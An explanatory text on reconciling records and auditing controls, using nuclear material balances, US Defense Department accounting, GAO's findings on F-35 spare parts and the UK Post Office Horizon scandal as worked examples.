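The gap of 1.1 kg is within two standard errors (1.41 kg), a common limit for what chance can plausibly explain. If nothing were missing and the errors were normally distributed, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 12 percent of the time, which is too often to justify an accusation. But the result doesn't prove that all the material is there, since it is also compatible with a real loss of up to about 2.5 kg.

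Under this test, a plant with worse instruments can attribute a larger gap to measurement error, so someone also has to limit that error. The IAEA publishes values that plants should be able to achieve in normal operation. The expected standard error for the whole balance is 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 percent at a plant that reprocesses plutonium, and 25 percent for separate waste storage. These values date from the 1970s. The agency also issues targets for individual measurements, which it updates regularly.

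#### Why small gaps in one direction matter

Suppose the plant has a gap of 1.1 kg every month for six months. Each month passes the test on its own, but the gaps add up to 6.6 kg. Random errors fall in both directions and partly cancel over time, so the standard error of the total gap grows more slowly than the total gap.

It grows even more slowly because each month's closing inventory is also the next month's opening inventory. If the plant measures it 0.2 kg too low, one month's gap is 0.2 kg too large and the next month's is 0.2 kg too small. Over six months, only the errors in the first opening inventory, the last closing inventory, and the receipts and shipments remain:

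√(0.3² + 6 × (0.4² + 0.4²) + 0.3²) = √2.10 ≈ 1.45 kg

The total of 6.6 kg is more than four and a half times this figure, so chance is a very poor explanation. The total would have passed the limit of two standard errors after two months. The IAEA calls this running total cumulative MUF.

The plant has to find the cause, but it may not be theft. If the scale at the shipping dock reads slightly low, the plant will record less material leaving than actually left, and some will seem to disappear every month. The calculation assumed independent errors, but a faulty scale repeats the same error each time.

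If a warehouse is three units short of a product at every count and staff reset the system's figure each time, no single count will show a large gap, so someone needs to add up the adjustments over the year.

### Closing a gap without explaining it

The quickest way to make two records agree is to change one to match the other, which accountants call forced balancing. GAO's *Financial Audit* (1998) reports that auditors found reconciliation problems at 10 of 22 US government agencies, which together made about 47 percent of federal payments in fiscal year 1997. These agencies either reconciled late or merely changed their accounts to match the Treasury's figures, without knowing which figure, if either, was correct. Some also wrote off large amounts without adequate support. The unreconciled differences ran to billions of dollars, and GAO said they were one reason it could not give an opinion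 on the government's accounts for that year.

Staff may still be tempted to force the records to match because the Treasury requires agencies' balances to match its own. At the Department of Defense, they can meet that requirement with one summary entry in a suspense account. The department's rules define this as a "forced balance entry" and do not accept it as an adequate reconciliation. Staff must check individual vouchers to find out what caused the difference. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service also instructs agencies, "Do not adjust agency records to Treasury data."

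Good rules have not solved the department's problems. DoD's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* lists 26 material weaknesses, or serious faults in its controls, including those over its balance with the Treasury, its inventory and unsupported accounting adjustments. DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026) reports that the inspector general gave no opinion on the department's accounts for that year because the department could not provide enough reliable evidence. (DoW stands for Department of War, the department's secondary name since September 2025.) Staff had never entered some assets, such as those of the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in the system that should track them, so better matching alone would not fix these problems.

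#### Write-offs

A write-off removes a difference from the books without explaining it. This can be reasonable for small amounts, and the Bureau of the Fiscal Service may write off deposit differences of $50 or less after six months. But a write-off should not look like a correction. The IAEA uses "correction" for an entry that fixes a known mistake or improves an earlier measurement, and a correction must identify the entry it changes. If a gap remains between the books and the nuclear material, the IAEA calls the entry that records it an "adjustment."

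In the warehouse, reversing the duplicate receipt of 12 units is a correction, while adding the 4 surplus units is an adjustment. Once the late shipment is in the log, an accountant could make the system match the shelves with a single entry of −8. The total would be right, but a later reader would not see the clerk's mistake or the unexplained surplus.

#### Ageing suspense accounts

A suspense account becomes a problem when items stay in it. The staff who remember the transaction move on, and documents get lost.

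The balance alone is a poor measure of the problem because receipts and payments offset each other. An unidentified receipt of $90,000 and an unidentified payment of $88,000 leave a balance of only $2,000. A reviewer should therefore see every item, with its amount and original transaction date. The original date matters because staff can make an old item look recent by reversing it and entering it again.

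DoD requires staff to move items from suspense to the right account within 60 business days of the transaction. Once a year, the chief financial officer must certify that no balance is older than that and explain any exceptions. The department's accounting service must be able to list the individual vouchers that account for the differences.

#### Matching rules that are too loose

Programs can match far more entries than people can, but staff usually check only the entries that the program failed to match. If the matching rule is too loose, errors end up among the matched entries, which nobody checks. Suppose a program pairs any two payments whose amounts are within 5 percent and whose dates are within five days. The log shows $5,000 to a regular supplier, but the payment never went through. The bank statement shows $5,100 to an account that nobody recognises. The program pairs them, hiding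 both a payment that didn't happen and one that nobody logged.

Group matching carries an even greater risk of chance matches. Twenty leftover entries can form more than a million combinations, so a program that tries them all will often find a group that adds up to the right amount, even if its entries are unrelated.

A target for the match rate can encourage staff to loosen the matching rules. DoD requires a match rate of 99 percent each month at each of its main control points. This is sensible, but staff could reach it by widening the permitted difference in amount or date. Even if staff keep the rules strict, a 99 percent match rate leaves 10,000 unmatched entries in every million, and the largest payments may be among them. Managers should therefore see the value of the unmatched entries as well as the match rate, and staff should need their approval to change the rules. Requiring matched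 entries to have the same reference number and, where both records show it, the same receiving account will leave staff more entries to examine but produce fewer false matches.

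## How internal auditors test whether the reconciliation works

Internal auditors need more than the finished paperwork to test a reconciliation, because it can look tidy even if the matching rules are too loose or an accountant copied last month's reconciliation and changed the date. They first test the design by asking whether the comparison would catch an error if staff did it properly. They then test the operation by checking whether staff did the comparison on time and resolved every difference.

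The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Internal Controls* (2020), part of its audit manual, adds a stage in between, in which a control is in place because it has worked once. The control is operating only if it keeps working over time. A correct reconciliation from March shows that staff know how to do one, but they may still have skipped August's.

Auditors test design first. If they find a design fault and management accepts it, they usually don't need to test operation as well, according to the IIA handbook. They may still investigate what the fault has already cost and whether anyone has used it to steal.

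### The questions and the evidence

Many internal auditors plan this work in a risk and control matrix. Each row starts with an objective, such as stock records that match what is on the shelves, then lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious that is, and which control should deal with it. The last columns record the auditor's view of the control's design, the tests of its operation and the final judgement. The IIA recommends filling in the matrix with the responsible manager, who knows the risks better than the auditor. But the manager may also have overlooked a risk, such as goods leaving through a side door.

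For the design of a stock or bank reconciliation, the main questions are these:

| Design question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does it cover every site and account? | Leases and bank confirmations, which the auditor compares with the list that staff reconcile |
| Would the second record show the error? | Who observed the events, who wrote the record and who can change it |
| Is it frequent and prompt enough? | The timetable, and how much could go missing between two comparisons |
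| Are the duties separate? | System access rights and the staff rota |
| Can the preparer recognise a problem? | Training records and a conversation about a difficult case |
| Does a difference lead to action? | Written deadlines, tolerances and approval limits |

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada warns that one fatal flaw can make a control ineffective, so a strong answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. Its example of a possible timing problem is a monthly control that staff perform three months late.

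The questions about operation need evidence from the whole period:

| Operating question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Did staff do every reconciliation? | The files, which the auditor checks against a calendar of all those due |
| Did they finish on time? | The times at which the system saved the files, not the dates typed on them |
| Was the preparer independent? | Login records and the rota for that day |
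| Did they use the right records? | The auditor's own copies of the same records |
| Did they resolve the differences? | Original documents and the correcting entries |
| Did the reviewer examine the work? | Questions, returned drafts and the preparer's answers |

### Five tests in order

#### Walking through one reconciliation

In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one reconciliation from beginning to end with the people who did it. In the warehouse case, they would examine the count sheets, the settings of the stock report, the collection note for the late lorry, the reversal of the duplicate receipt and the supervisor's approval. The auditor asks to see each document instead of accepting a description. Canadian assurance standards, which the Office of the Auditor General of Canada quotes in its manual, also require auditors to do more than question the responsible staff when determining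 whether a control is in place.

It helps auditors to ask about awkward cases, such as what the accountant does when a collection note is missing or who counts when the usual counter is on holiday. The answers can show that a sensible written procedure doesn't work in practice. For instance, if the stock report takes two hours to run, everyone may be using yesterday's report.

The auditor should choose the month. Staff who know that an auditor is coming will probably offer a good one.

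#### Inspecting a sample

Next, the auditor inspects the paperwork for a sample of reconciliations. The sample should come from a list of all the reconciliations that were due, such as one per warehouse per month. If the auditor picks from the folder of finished work, the sample can't include a reconciliation that nobody did.

Before opening the first file, the auditor writes down what will count as a failure, such as a delay of more than five working days, a preparer who also handles the stock, or a difference whose explanation has no supporting document. Without this definition, the auditor is tempted to excuse faults one by one. A missing file also counts as a failure, and the auditor shouldn't replace it with another.

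#### Repeating the comparison

A reconciliation can be fully documented and still be wrong. In reperformance, auditors repeat the comparison using source records they obtained themselves, and look at the accountant's result only afterwards. They download the transactions from the bank and run the stock report with fresh settings. An auditor who starts from the accountant's spreadsheet will repeat its mistakes. If the accountant's export stopped after 10,000 rows, the auditor's comparison will stop there too.

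Nobody can repeat a physical count for a past date. The auditor can recheck the original count sheets, or count the shelves today and use the log to calculate what was there before, but the second method relies on the log that the count is meant to check. A better option is to attend the next count and recount some shelves without seeing the counters' figures.

If the auditor and the accountant reach different results, one of them has made a mistake or the records have changed since, for example because the bank corrected an entry. The auditor has to find out which before calling the reconciliation a failure.

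#### Following old differences

The auditor then picks differences that are several months old and traces how each was resolved. For the duplicate receipt in the warehouse, there should be one reversal of 12 units, with the delivery note attached and another person's approval. For the surplus of 4 units, there might be a credit note to a customer who received 16 units instead of 20. A payment that staff explained as a timing difference in January should appear in the other record soon afterwards. If it is no longer on the list of differences but never appeared in the other record, someone removed it without resolving it.

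Auditors can also start from the adjustments in the ledger and look for the reconciliation that explains each one. If an entry exactly matches the month's difference, is dated the day before the deadline and has no supporting document, someone probably made it to force the records to agree.

#### Planting a discrepancy

The tests described so far depend on errors that happened to occur. If staff report no differences for a year, the records may have agreed, or staff may not have looked. An auditor can tell which by creating a small discrepancy and seeing whether staff find it.

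Planting a test error needs the written consent of a senior manager outside the team, and as few other people as possible should know. The auditor records what was planted, where and when, in a sealed note that a third person keeps. In the warehouse, the auditor could move 20 units to a locked room the evening before the count without recording the move in the system. Moving real goods is safer than adding a false delivery to the ledger, which might trigger a payment or end up in the published accounts. A second trial could add goods that the system doesn't list, to see whether the counters notice them.

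The discrepancy has to be larger than the tolerance, or staff would be right to ignore it. If the tolerance is $100 and each unit is worth $10, hiding 8 units would not test the reconciliation. Even hiding 12 might not be enough, because an unrelated surplus of 4 units would reduce the gap from $120 to $80.

The auditor records whether staff found the gap, how long it took and how they explained it. A wrong explanation can be more worrying than a failure to notice the gap. If the accountant attributes the 20 missing units to late paperwork, the auditor should re-examine earlier gaps that were explained as "timing differences". The auditor must put the goods back promptly, and must reveal the test at once if suspicion falls on an employee.

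### What a signature proves

Most reconciliations end with a reviewer's signature or a click on "approve". This shows that someone signed off, but not whether they examined the differences or even opened the file.

The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a body for American auditors of listed companies, says that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a control is effective. It tells auditors to look at how the reviewer identified, investigated and resolved significant differences, what information they used, and whether they had enough competence and authority. Asking management is not enough on its own.

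External auditors have often fallen short here. The PCAOB (2013) issued a staff alert because its inspectors kept finding significant deficiencies in audits of internal control, and the alert covered the testing of management reviews, among other topics.

Drafts the reviewer sent back and specific questions answered with documents are good evidence of a real review. The auditor can also pick a difference and ask the reviewer why the explanation for it was convincing. Approval times may reveal an inadequate review, such as forty reconciliations approved in six minutes. If the auditor reperforms an approved reconciliation and finds an obvious error, both the preparer and the reviewer have failed.

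### How much a clean sample supports

If an auditor inspects 25 items and finds no failures, the failure rate is probably low, but it may still be higher than management would like.

Let *p* be the share of all items that fail. An item chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such items all pass with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5 percent of items fail, the probability that all 59 items in a sample pass is 0.95^59, or about 4.8 percent, and it is lower at any higher failure rate. If all 59 pass, the auditor can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. A sample of 58 isn't quite enough, because 0.95^58 is about 5.1 percent.

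To find the limit for any clean sample, the auditor sets (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Items tested, no failures | Failure rate is below, at 95 percent confidence | Chance of a clean sample if 5 percent fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 28% |
| 59 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost zero |

A quick approximation is 3 divided by *n*, which gives 12 percent for 25 items and 1 percent for 299. Even if staff find all five planted discrepancies, as in the first row, they could still be missing more than four in ten discrepancies overall.

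A 95 percent confidence level means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a clean sample would appear at most 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that this particular rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand.

#### What the formula assumes

The auditor must draw the items at random from a complete list for the whole year. Fifty-nine items taken from the top of the pile, or from one quiet month, don't support the conclusion for the year. Even a random sample supports it only for the year as a whole. The yearly failure rate could be below 5 percent even if the reconciliation failed often during two weeks when a temporary clerk did the work.

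The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor notices only half of them, a sample of 59 with no failures found supports a failure rate below about 10 percent, not 5. The formula also treats all failures alike, so a reconciliation done a day late counts as much as one used to hide a theft.

A sample of 59 items supports a failure rate below 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, only if the auditor finds no failures. With one failure, the upper limit rises to about 7.8 percent. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 items to support a rate below 5 percent. An auditor who planned for 59, found one failure and then tested another 34 without finding any falls slightly short of 95 percent confidence, because the process had two chances to pass. A process with a 5 percent failure rate would pass this two-stage test about 7.5 percent of the time.

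The formula assumes a population much larger than the sample, but a monthly reconciliation happens only twelve times a year. If two of the twelve are bad and the auditor inspects three at random, the auditor has a 55 percent chance of missing both. It makes more sense to inspect all twelve and use the formula for the thousands of entries in them.

### Testing every item by software

If both records are digital and the auditor can state the failure as a precise rule, a program can test every item. This works much better than sampling when errors are rare. For example, if 40 of 200,000 payments went to a bank account that someone had changed the day before, a random sample of 59 would have only about a 1 percent chance of including any of them. A program that compares payment dates with the dates of account changes would list all 40.

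Testing every entry removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but the auditor's program can still pair the wrong entries, just as the company's can. It also can't find an event that is missing from both records, or a problem the auditor didn't think to test for. The program can check that every difference has an explanation, but a person has to judge whether the explanation is true.

Auditors should examine some of the matched entries by hand, as well as the entries that the program rejects. If the program rejects thousands, they will have to examine a sample of those.

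### GAO's finding on F-35 spare parts

Companies rarely publish their internal audit reports. GAO examines the Department of Defense from outside, but its published work on spare parts for the F-35 fighter jet shows the same kind of testing.

The air forces that fly the F-35 share a pool of spare parts instead of buying their own. The U.S. Department of Defense owns the pool, and two main contractors, Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney, manage it. GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023) examined how the department accounted for parts at more than 50 sites away from the contractors' main facilities, such as military bases and subcontractors' warehouses.

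#### The records and the failed count

Only the contractors had full records of the parts. The department hadn't originally intended to own them. In 2012 the programme's steering board declared that any part not installed on an aircraft was government property, but the department made no plan to track those parts.

In fiscal year 2019 the F-35 programme office began an inventory to create its own record of the parts in the pool. After spending about $12 million, it still couldn't give their cost, total quantity or locations, and it kept relying on the contractors' figures.

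The department could at least have tested the contractors' controls over those figures. The Defense Contract Management Agency reviews contractors' property systems at least once every three years, but its Fort Worth office left most of one contractor's parts out of its reviews. The office agreed with the contractor that parts were no longer "government-furnished property" once the government had accepted them. Another office of the agency disagreed and included the parts that the second contractor managed. The department therefore had neither a complete record of its own for the first contractor's parts nor a full review of that contractor's controls.

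#### The losses

From May 2018 to October 2022, the first contractor lost, damaged or destroyed more than a million parts worth over $85 million. It had submitted about 60,000 of these losses, worth around $19 million, for review, and the programme office had reviewed less than 2 percent of all the losses. The losses the contractor hadn't submitted included 34 actuator doors worth over $3.2 million and 14 batteries worth over $2.1 million, all from the last quarter of 2019.

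GAO had to compile these figures by merging lists from the contractor, a subcontractor and the programme office and removing duplicates. Officials told GAO that the lists were incomplete and the true losses could be significantly higher. The values also left out transport and overhead costs.

According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Can't Account for Thousands of F-35 Parts, GAO Says* (2023), the programme office replied that it knew where the "vast majority" of the parts were. That may have been true, but the office had no complete record of its own to check the claim against.

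#### The recommendations and their status

GAO's main recommendation was that the department make every part in the pool accountable under a contract. It also asked for clearer guidance, a way for contractors to report losses in the meantime, and instructions for disposing of parts that were worn out or no longer needed. More than 19,000 such parts were waiting for instructions, some for up to five years, although federal rules allow 120 days.

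The department agreed to all four recommendations. It had already sent the contractor a contract change on 10 March 2023, and the contractor rejected it thirteen days later. The department then set completion dates in June and December 2024 and missed them. In July 2025 its representative told GAO that staff were still trying to get an update. GAO lists all four recommendations as open.

GAO's November 2026 follow-up, also called *F-35 Program*, covers the whole pool of about 26 million parts, worth some $31 billion, at more than 700 sites, so its totals aren't comparable with those from 2023. GAO found that the department's records were still unreliable and that its physical inventories didn't adequately test existence or completeness. As of March 2026, the programme office still didn't know the status of the lost parts worth $85 million.

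The office has spent at least $17 million on physical inventories since fiscal year 2020, yet its 2025 counts still missed parts, according to The Vanguard USA's news report on the follow-up, *GAO*. About 17,000 parts in repair or maintenance, worth at least $1.3 billion, were not in the department's system. These parts aren't necessarily missing. A GAO spokesperson said the contractors typically had separate records of them, though those records might also be wrong or incomplete (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B*).

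The Vanguard USA also reports that the department's system has no connection to the contractors' systems, and that only 29 percent of the part records in a December 2025 submission included serial numbers. Without serial numbers, a program can compare how many tyres of one type each record lists, but can't tell whether they are the same tyres.

By March 2026, the contractor had submitted about $28 million of losses from 2012 to 2025 through a bulk reporting process that began in 2025, and the government had held it liable for about $6 million. Even with the $19 million the contractor had submitted by 2022, the total is still well short of $85 million.

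GAO made four new recommendations, and the department accepted them all. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges DOW to Tighten Oversight of F-35 Parts*, one is to establish procedures for confirming that sites submit loss reports and for analysing trends in the losses. The others concern guidance, training and staffing for the officers who account for the parts. The department expects to finish a full inventory by March 2027, according to *Pentagon Cannot Track $31 Billion Worth of F-35 Parts*, a report by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg that draws on the American trade press. Given the earlier dates, the inventory may well be late.

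### How to write the finding

An audit finding usually has five parts: the criterion (what should happen), the condition (what the auditor found), the cause, the effect and the action. GAO's 2023 finding fits this form well.

| Part | The F-35 finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Department policy requires accountable property records from the time the government receives or accepts a part |
| Condition | The programme office did not enter parts at more than 50 sites in such a system and relied on the contractors' records |
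| Cause | Officials and contractors disagreed about whether the parts were government-furnished property, and the guidance was unclear |
| Effect | The office could not verify the losses that contractors reported or find the ones they did not report |
| Action | Make every part accountable under a contract, and set up another way to report losses until then |

The criterion should come from a rule or an agreed objective, since otherwise management can dismiss the finding as the auditor's preference. The condition should be specific enough for someone else to check, such as "7 of the 59 reconciliations we tested were more than five working days late" rather than "Reconciliations were often late", which is easy to dispute.

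The cause is the hardest part of a finding for auditors to write, because it is easy to restate the condition instead. "Staff did not reconcile the account because they did not follow the procedure" doesn't explain why they didn't follow it. The reason might be that the bank closed an online login when an employee left, and nobody asked for a new one. The action would then be to get a new login and give a second person access, since more training would not fix the problem.

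The action also needs an owner with the power to carry it out. GAO addressed its recommendations to a named office in the department, but the contract change needed the contractor's agreement. Recommending an interim way to report losses was therefore a sensible precaution, although the department didn't complete that step on time either.

#### Judging severity

A high failure rate doesn't always make a finding severe. Twenty reconciliations that were each a day late may matter less than one bank account that nobody ever reconciled.

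In the United States, GAO says a deficiency in internal control over financial reporting exists when the design or operation of a control doesn't allow staff, in their normal work, to prevent misstatements or to detect and correct them in time. A deficiency is a material weakness if, alone or together with others, it creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented, or detected and corrected, in time. A material weakness can therefore exist even if no one has found an error in the accounts.

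The F-35 parts easily meet that test. The department's auditors have reported a material weakness in the programme since fiscal year 2019. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon fails another audit restates 2028 goal to finally pass* (2025) quotes the auditors as saying they couldn't state the size of the misstatement because the department couldn't provide reliable data on the existence, completeness or value of the parts.

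Internal auditors also consider losses that would never affect the published accounts. They would ask how much stock someone could carry out of the warehouse's side door before the next count, how many people have a key, and whether another control, such as a camera, would reveal the theft. If the door leads to a room full of phones, the finding could be serious even though little has gone missing so far.

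A finding's rating often determines who is told about it and how soon management must act, but it doesn't guarantee that management will act. The British bank Barings, for example, collapsed in 1995 after its internal auditors had warned about the risk. When management reports that it has fixed a fault, the auditor should repeat the test that found it before closing the finding.

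## The Post Office Horizon case

In 1999 the UK Post Office began moving its branches from paper accounts to Horizon, a till and accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Most branches are run by subpostmasters, who are self-employed and work under contract. They regularly compared Horizon's cash figure with the cash in their drawers, but the Post Office assumed in advance that Horizon's figure was right and treated any shortfall as the subpostmaster's debt. Courts convicted hundreds of people of theft, fraud or false accounting based on those shortfalls.

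### How a branch balanced its cash

Horizon calculated the cash a branch should hold from the transactions it had recorded:

expected cash = opening cash + money received − money paid out

Mr Justice Fraser, the High Court judge who heard the subpostmasters' claims, explains in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019) that when a customer pays £8.40 for a book of stamps, the branch's cash rises by £8.40 and its stock falls by one book. A count can check both figures. But much of a branch's work is for outside clients and involves no stock. If a clerk takes a deposit for a bank, only the cash changes.

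Subpostmasters counted the cash at the end of the day and typed the total into Horizon. They also counted the stock and closed the accounts at the end of each trading period, which lasted a week in the early years and later four or five weeks. If the count was short, they had to put in the missing money or accept it as a debt before the branch could start its next period. They could ring a helpline, but Horizon had no option to dispute a figure when closing the accounts.

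A subpostmaster who stole cash could also lie about the cash count, so the Post Office had good reason not to accept every count at face value. It had no equally good reason to trust Horizon's figure without question. A shortfall could result from theft, a miscount or giving a customer too much change, but also from Horizon recording something that never happened.

The Post Office's own contract didn't support its approach. The older standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for losses caused by their assistants, so someone had to establish the cause of a loss before the subpostmaster owed anything. The Post Office promised a full investigation to Mrs Stubbs, one of the subpostmasters who later sued. According to the High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation* judgment, the investigation apparently consisted of Fujitsu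 asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

In 2007 Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, defended himself without a lawyer against a Post Office claim for a shortfall of about £26,000. The court treated the accounts he had signed as binding unless he could show they were wrong. He lost, and the court ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000.

Some subpostmasters who couldn't pay the shortfall typed in the cash total Horizon expected so they could open the next day. This practice, called forced balancing, let prosecutors charge them with false accounting, which was much easier to prove than theft because the subpostmasters had signed a figure that did not match the cash.

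### Three faults and the records that would have exposed them

In December 2019 the High Court ruled on how well Horizon worked, a question the parties had agreed it should settle as a preliminary step (*Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, 2019). Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the faults and the years in which branches experienced them.

Horizon used double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in two places so that the totals should always balance. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, told the court that businesses count cash and stock only occasionally because it takes time, while anyone can check the totals at a desk. He said that if a clerk changes one column and forgets the other, the totals stop balancing and the date of the entry shows where to find the mistake. However, the check can't find an event that the system recorded twice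 with both sides complete, because the totals still balance.

#### The Dalmellington fault

In October 2015 the subpostmaster at Dalmellington, in Scotland, moved £8,000 from the main branch to an outreach branch, a small counter that opens for a few hours a week.

1. The main branch sealed the cash in a pouch with a barcode and recorded that it had left.
2. At the outreach branch, the subpostmaster scanned the barcode, and Horizon added £8,000 to the branch's cash.
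3. The screen should then have closed, but it stayed open. Each time the subpostmaster pressed Enter, Horizon added the same pouch again.
4. After four entries Horizon showed £32,000 received, while the pouch contained £8,000.

Horizon had recorded four receipts for one pouch, so even a perfect count would have come up £24,000 short. Each entry balanced, so the error didn't show in the totals. The main branch's dispatch record would have exposed it because it showed the pouch leaving only once. Matching pouch numbers one to one would have left three receipts over, and the sealed pouch and its paperwork would have shown whether there had been one delivery or four.

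Fujitsu later found 112 cases of duplicated pouches over about five years. Staff or subpostmasters had already corrected all but four of them, so comparing the two records worked when someone did it. But a technical report published by the Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2025) lists Dalmellington among the faults the Post Office had not acknowledged, so a subpostmaster who didn't spot the extra receipts had no reason to suspect them.

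#### The Callendar Square fault

Larger branches divide their cash into stock units, often one for each clerk. If a clerk moves £1,000 from unit A to unit B, Horizon should record £1,000 leaving A and £1,000 arriving in B. At Callendar Square, a branch in Falkirk, one counter sometimes stopped receiving updates from the others. It still showed a transfer as waiting after a clerk had accepted it elsewhere, so someone accepted it again. Horizon would then record £1,000 leaving A and £2,000 arriving in B, and the branch would appear to be £1,000 short.

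The record of the transfer out of A was enough to expose the fault. Moving cash between two drawers can't change the branch's total, so transfers in and out must be equal. A program could have checked this at every branch each night without any outside record, yet branches experienced the fault from 2000 to 2006.

#### The receipts and payments mismatch

In September 2010 a different fault hid shortfalls and surpluses. When Horizon found one at the end of an accounting period, it prompted the user to move the amount to a suspense account. A user who pressed "cancel" at that point and then carried on could close the accounts with no discrepancy showing, although it remained in the Post Office's central accounts.

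Suppose a branch was £500 short. Its own screen would show that it had balanced, while the central system would show a £500 loss. If the Post Office later used the central figure to correct the branch's account, the subpostmaster would face a £500 demand for a period that had apparently closed without any problem. If the branch had a surplus instead, it would lose the credit.

Comparing the central accounts with the branch's closing report would have exposed this fault. It was also visible in the branch's own totals, since receipts no longer equalled payments, but subpostmasters had to read the final report closely to notice. Fujitsu could identify the affected branches from error codes that the branches never saw.

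*Receipts and Payments Mismatch*, an internal Fujitsu note, describes the fault as causing discrepancies to be "lost". Fujitsu wrote it at the Post Office's request after a BBC documentary in February 2011 about subpostmasters whom the Post Office was pursuing for losses. Staff from the two companies had discussed the fault in 2010. They worried that branches would lose confidence in Horizon if they heard about it, and that some would use it to dispute other shortfalls.

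#### Why a low error rate was not enough

Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day and got almost all of them right, so the Post Office could argue that a fault was an unlikely explanation for any one shortfall. But if only one transaction in ten million went wrong, the network would still have about four faults a week. The branches where those faults caused shortfalls were the ones the Post Office was likely to investigate.

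To judge a particular shortfall, the Post Office would have had to compare the chance of a fault with the chance of a theft or mistake of the same size at that branch. Both chances are small on any given day. Checking the branch's transactions for a duplicate would have been much more informative than the error rate.

### What auditors and subpostmasters could check

The Post Office had its own auditors, who visited branches to check the accounts, cash and stock. They also made these checks when a branch changed hands, so that the new subpostmaster started from an agreed amount. They could arrive at any time, and the Post Office could suspend a subpostmaster over what they found. Fraser considered this entirely understandable.

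The auditors' visits to branches were a sensible defence against theft. But the auditors recounted the cash and compared it with the same Horizon figure, so they didn't test whether Horizon was right. At Dalmellington, they would have confirmed that the branch held £24,000 less than Horizon recorded. This would have ruled out a miscount and made the subpostmaster look guiltier, even though the missing cash had never existed.

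Other auditors examined the Post Office's accounts and Horizon's compliance with various standards. In 2011 Ernst & Young, the Post Office's external auditor, warned of weak control over privileged access to the Post Office's systems at Fujitsu. The warning concerned the log itself, but it didn't make the branch auditors more suspicious of Horizon's figures.

#### The archive of transactions

Fujitsu kept an archive of the branches' transactions, known as the audit data. An investigator could have used it to look for duplicate receipts or an entry that nobody in the branch had made. Subpostmasters had no access to the archive and could see only about two months of their own transactions on Horizon. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for extracts, but had to pay extra if it went over the contract's yearly limit. It therefore often pursued shortfalls without looking at the most detailed record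 available.

The archive was only a protected copy of what Horizon had recorded, so it would not have settled every case. It could show four entries for one pouch number within a few minutes, but the investigator still needed the dispatch record or the pouch to prove that the extra cash had never arrived.

#### Changes from outside the branch

Fraser also found that in the first version of Horizon, Fujitsu's support staff could remotely insert, edit or delete transaction data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Some of the entries they inserted looked as if someone in the branch had made them. In Horizon Online, which replaced the first version in 2010, a smaller group still had the access needed to change the data.

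Fujitsu's support staff sometimes needed to alter branch transactions remotely to repair a fault, and their ability to do so doesn't show that they caused most of the shortfalls. But it meant that people outside the branch could have created the entries, which removed one of the Post Office's main grounds for blaming the subpostmaster. The Post Office denied for years that anyone could make such changes remotely. An investigator who accepted that denial had no reason to ask Fujitsu for its support records, the best place to look for them.

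### Convictions and compensation

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In the previous 11 years there were 90 convictions, most of them after a Horizon pilot began in 1996. The yearly rate had risen more than sixfold. Such a sudden rise after a change of system was a good reason to test Horizon, although someone who trusted it could conclude that it was finally catching thieves.

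The Post Office brought most of the cases as private prosecutions, acting as both alleged victim and prosecutor. Public prosecutors brought others, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud with the Post Office's support, as Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports.

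The 555 subpostmasters whose group action led to Fraser's judgments settled with the Post Office in December 2019 for £57.75 million, most of which went on their legal and funding costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and the courts had overturned about 100 by early 2024. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, and Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards. The Westminster act doesn't cover the benefits cases, which the department is still reviewing.

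Many more people repaid shortfalls without going to court. By 30 September 2026 the compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 claimants and settled 87 percent of claims, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The scheme for people with overturned convictions closes to new submissions on 31 July 2027. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that people who accepted a fixed offer of £75,000 can ask for an independent review if they think the offer undervalued their claim.

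The government has also announced an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon. One such system, Capture, ran from floppy disks on individual branch computers. Kroll, an advisory firm, found in 2024 that it was probably faulty too. Capture wasn't connected to a network, so the problem of faulty branch software predates remote access and systems of Horizon's size.

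### The public inquiry

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into Horizon. Volume 1 of his report, published in July 2025, covers the effects on subpostmasters and their compensation. According to the inquiry's summary, the Post Office held some people liable for small sums, while courts wrongly sent others to prison. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened, and at least 59 had contemplated suicide, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. He also concluded that people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office kept insisting that the system's data was accurate.

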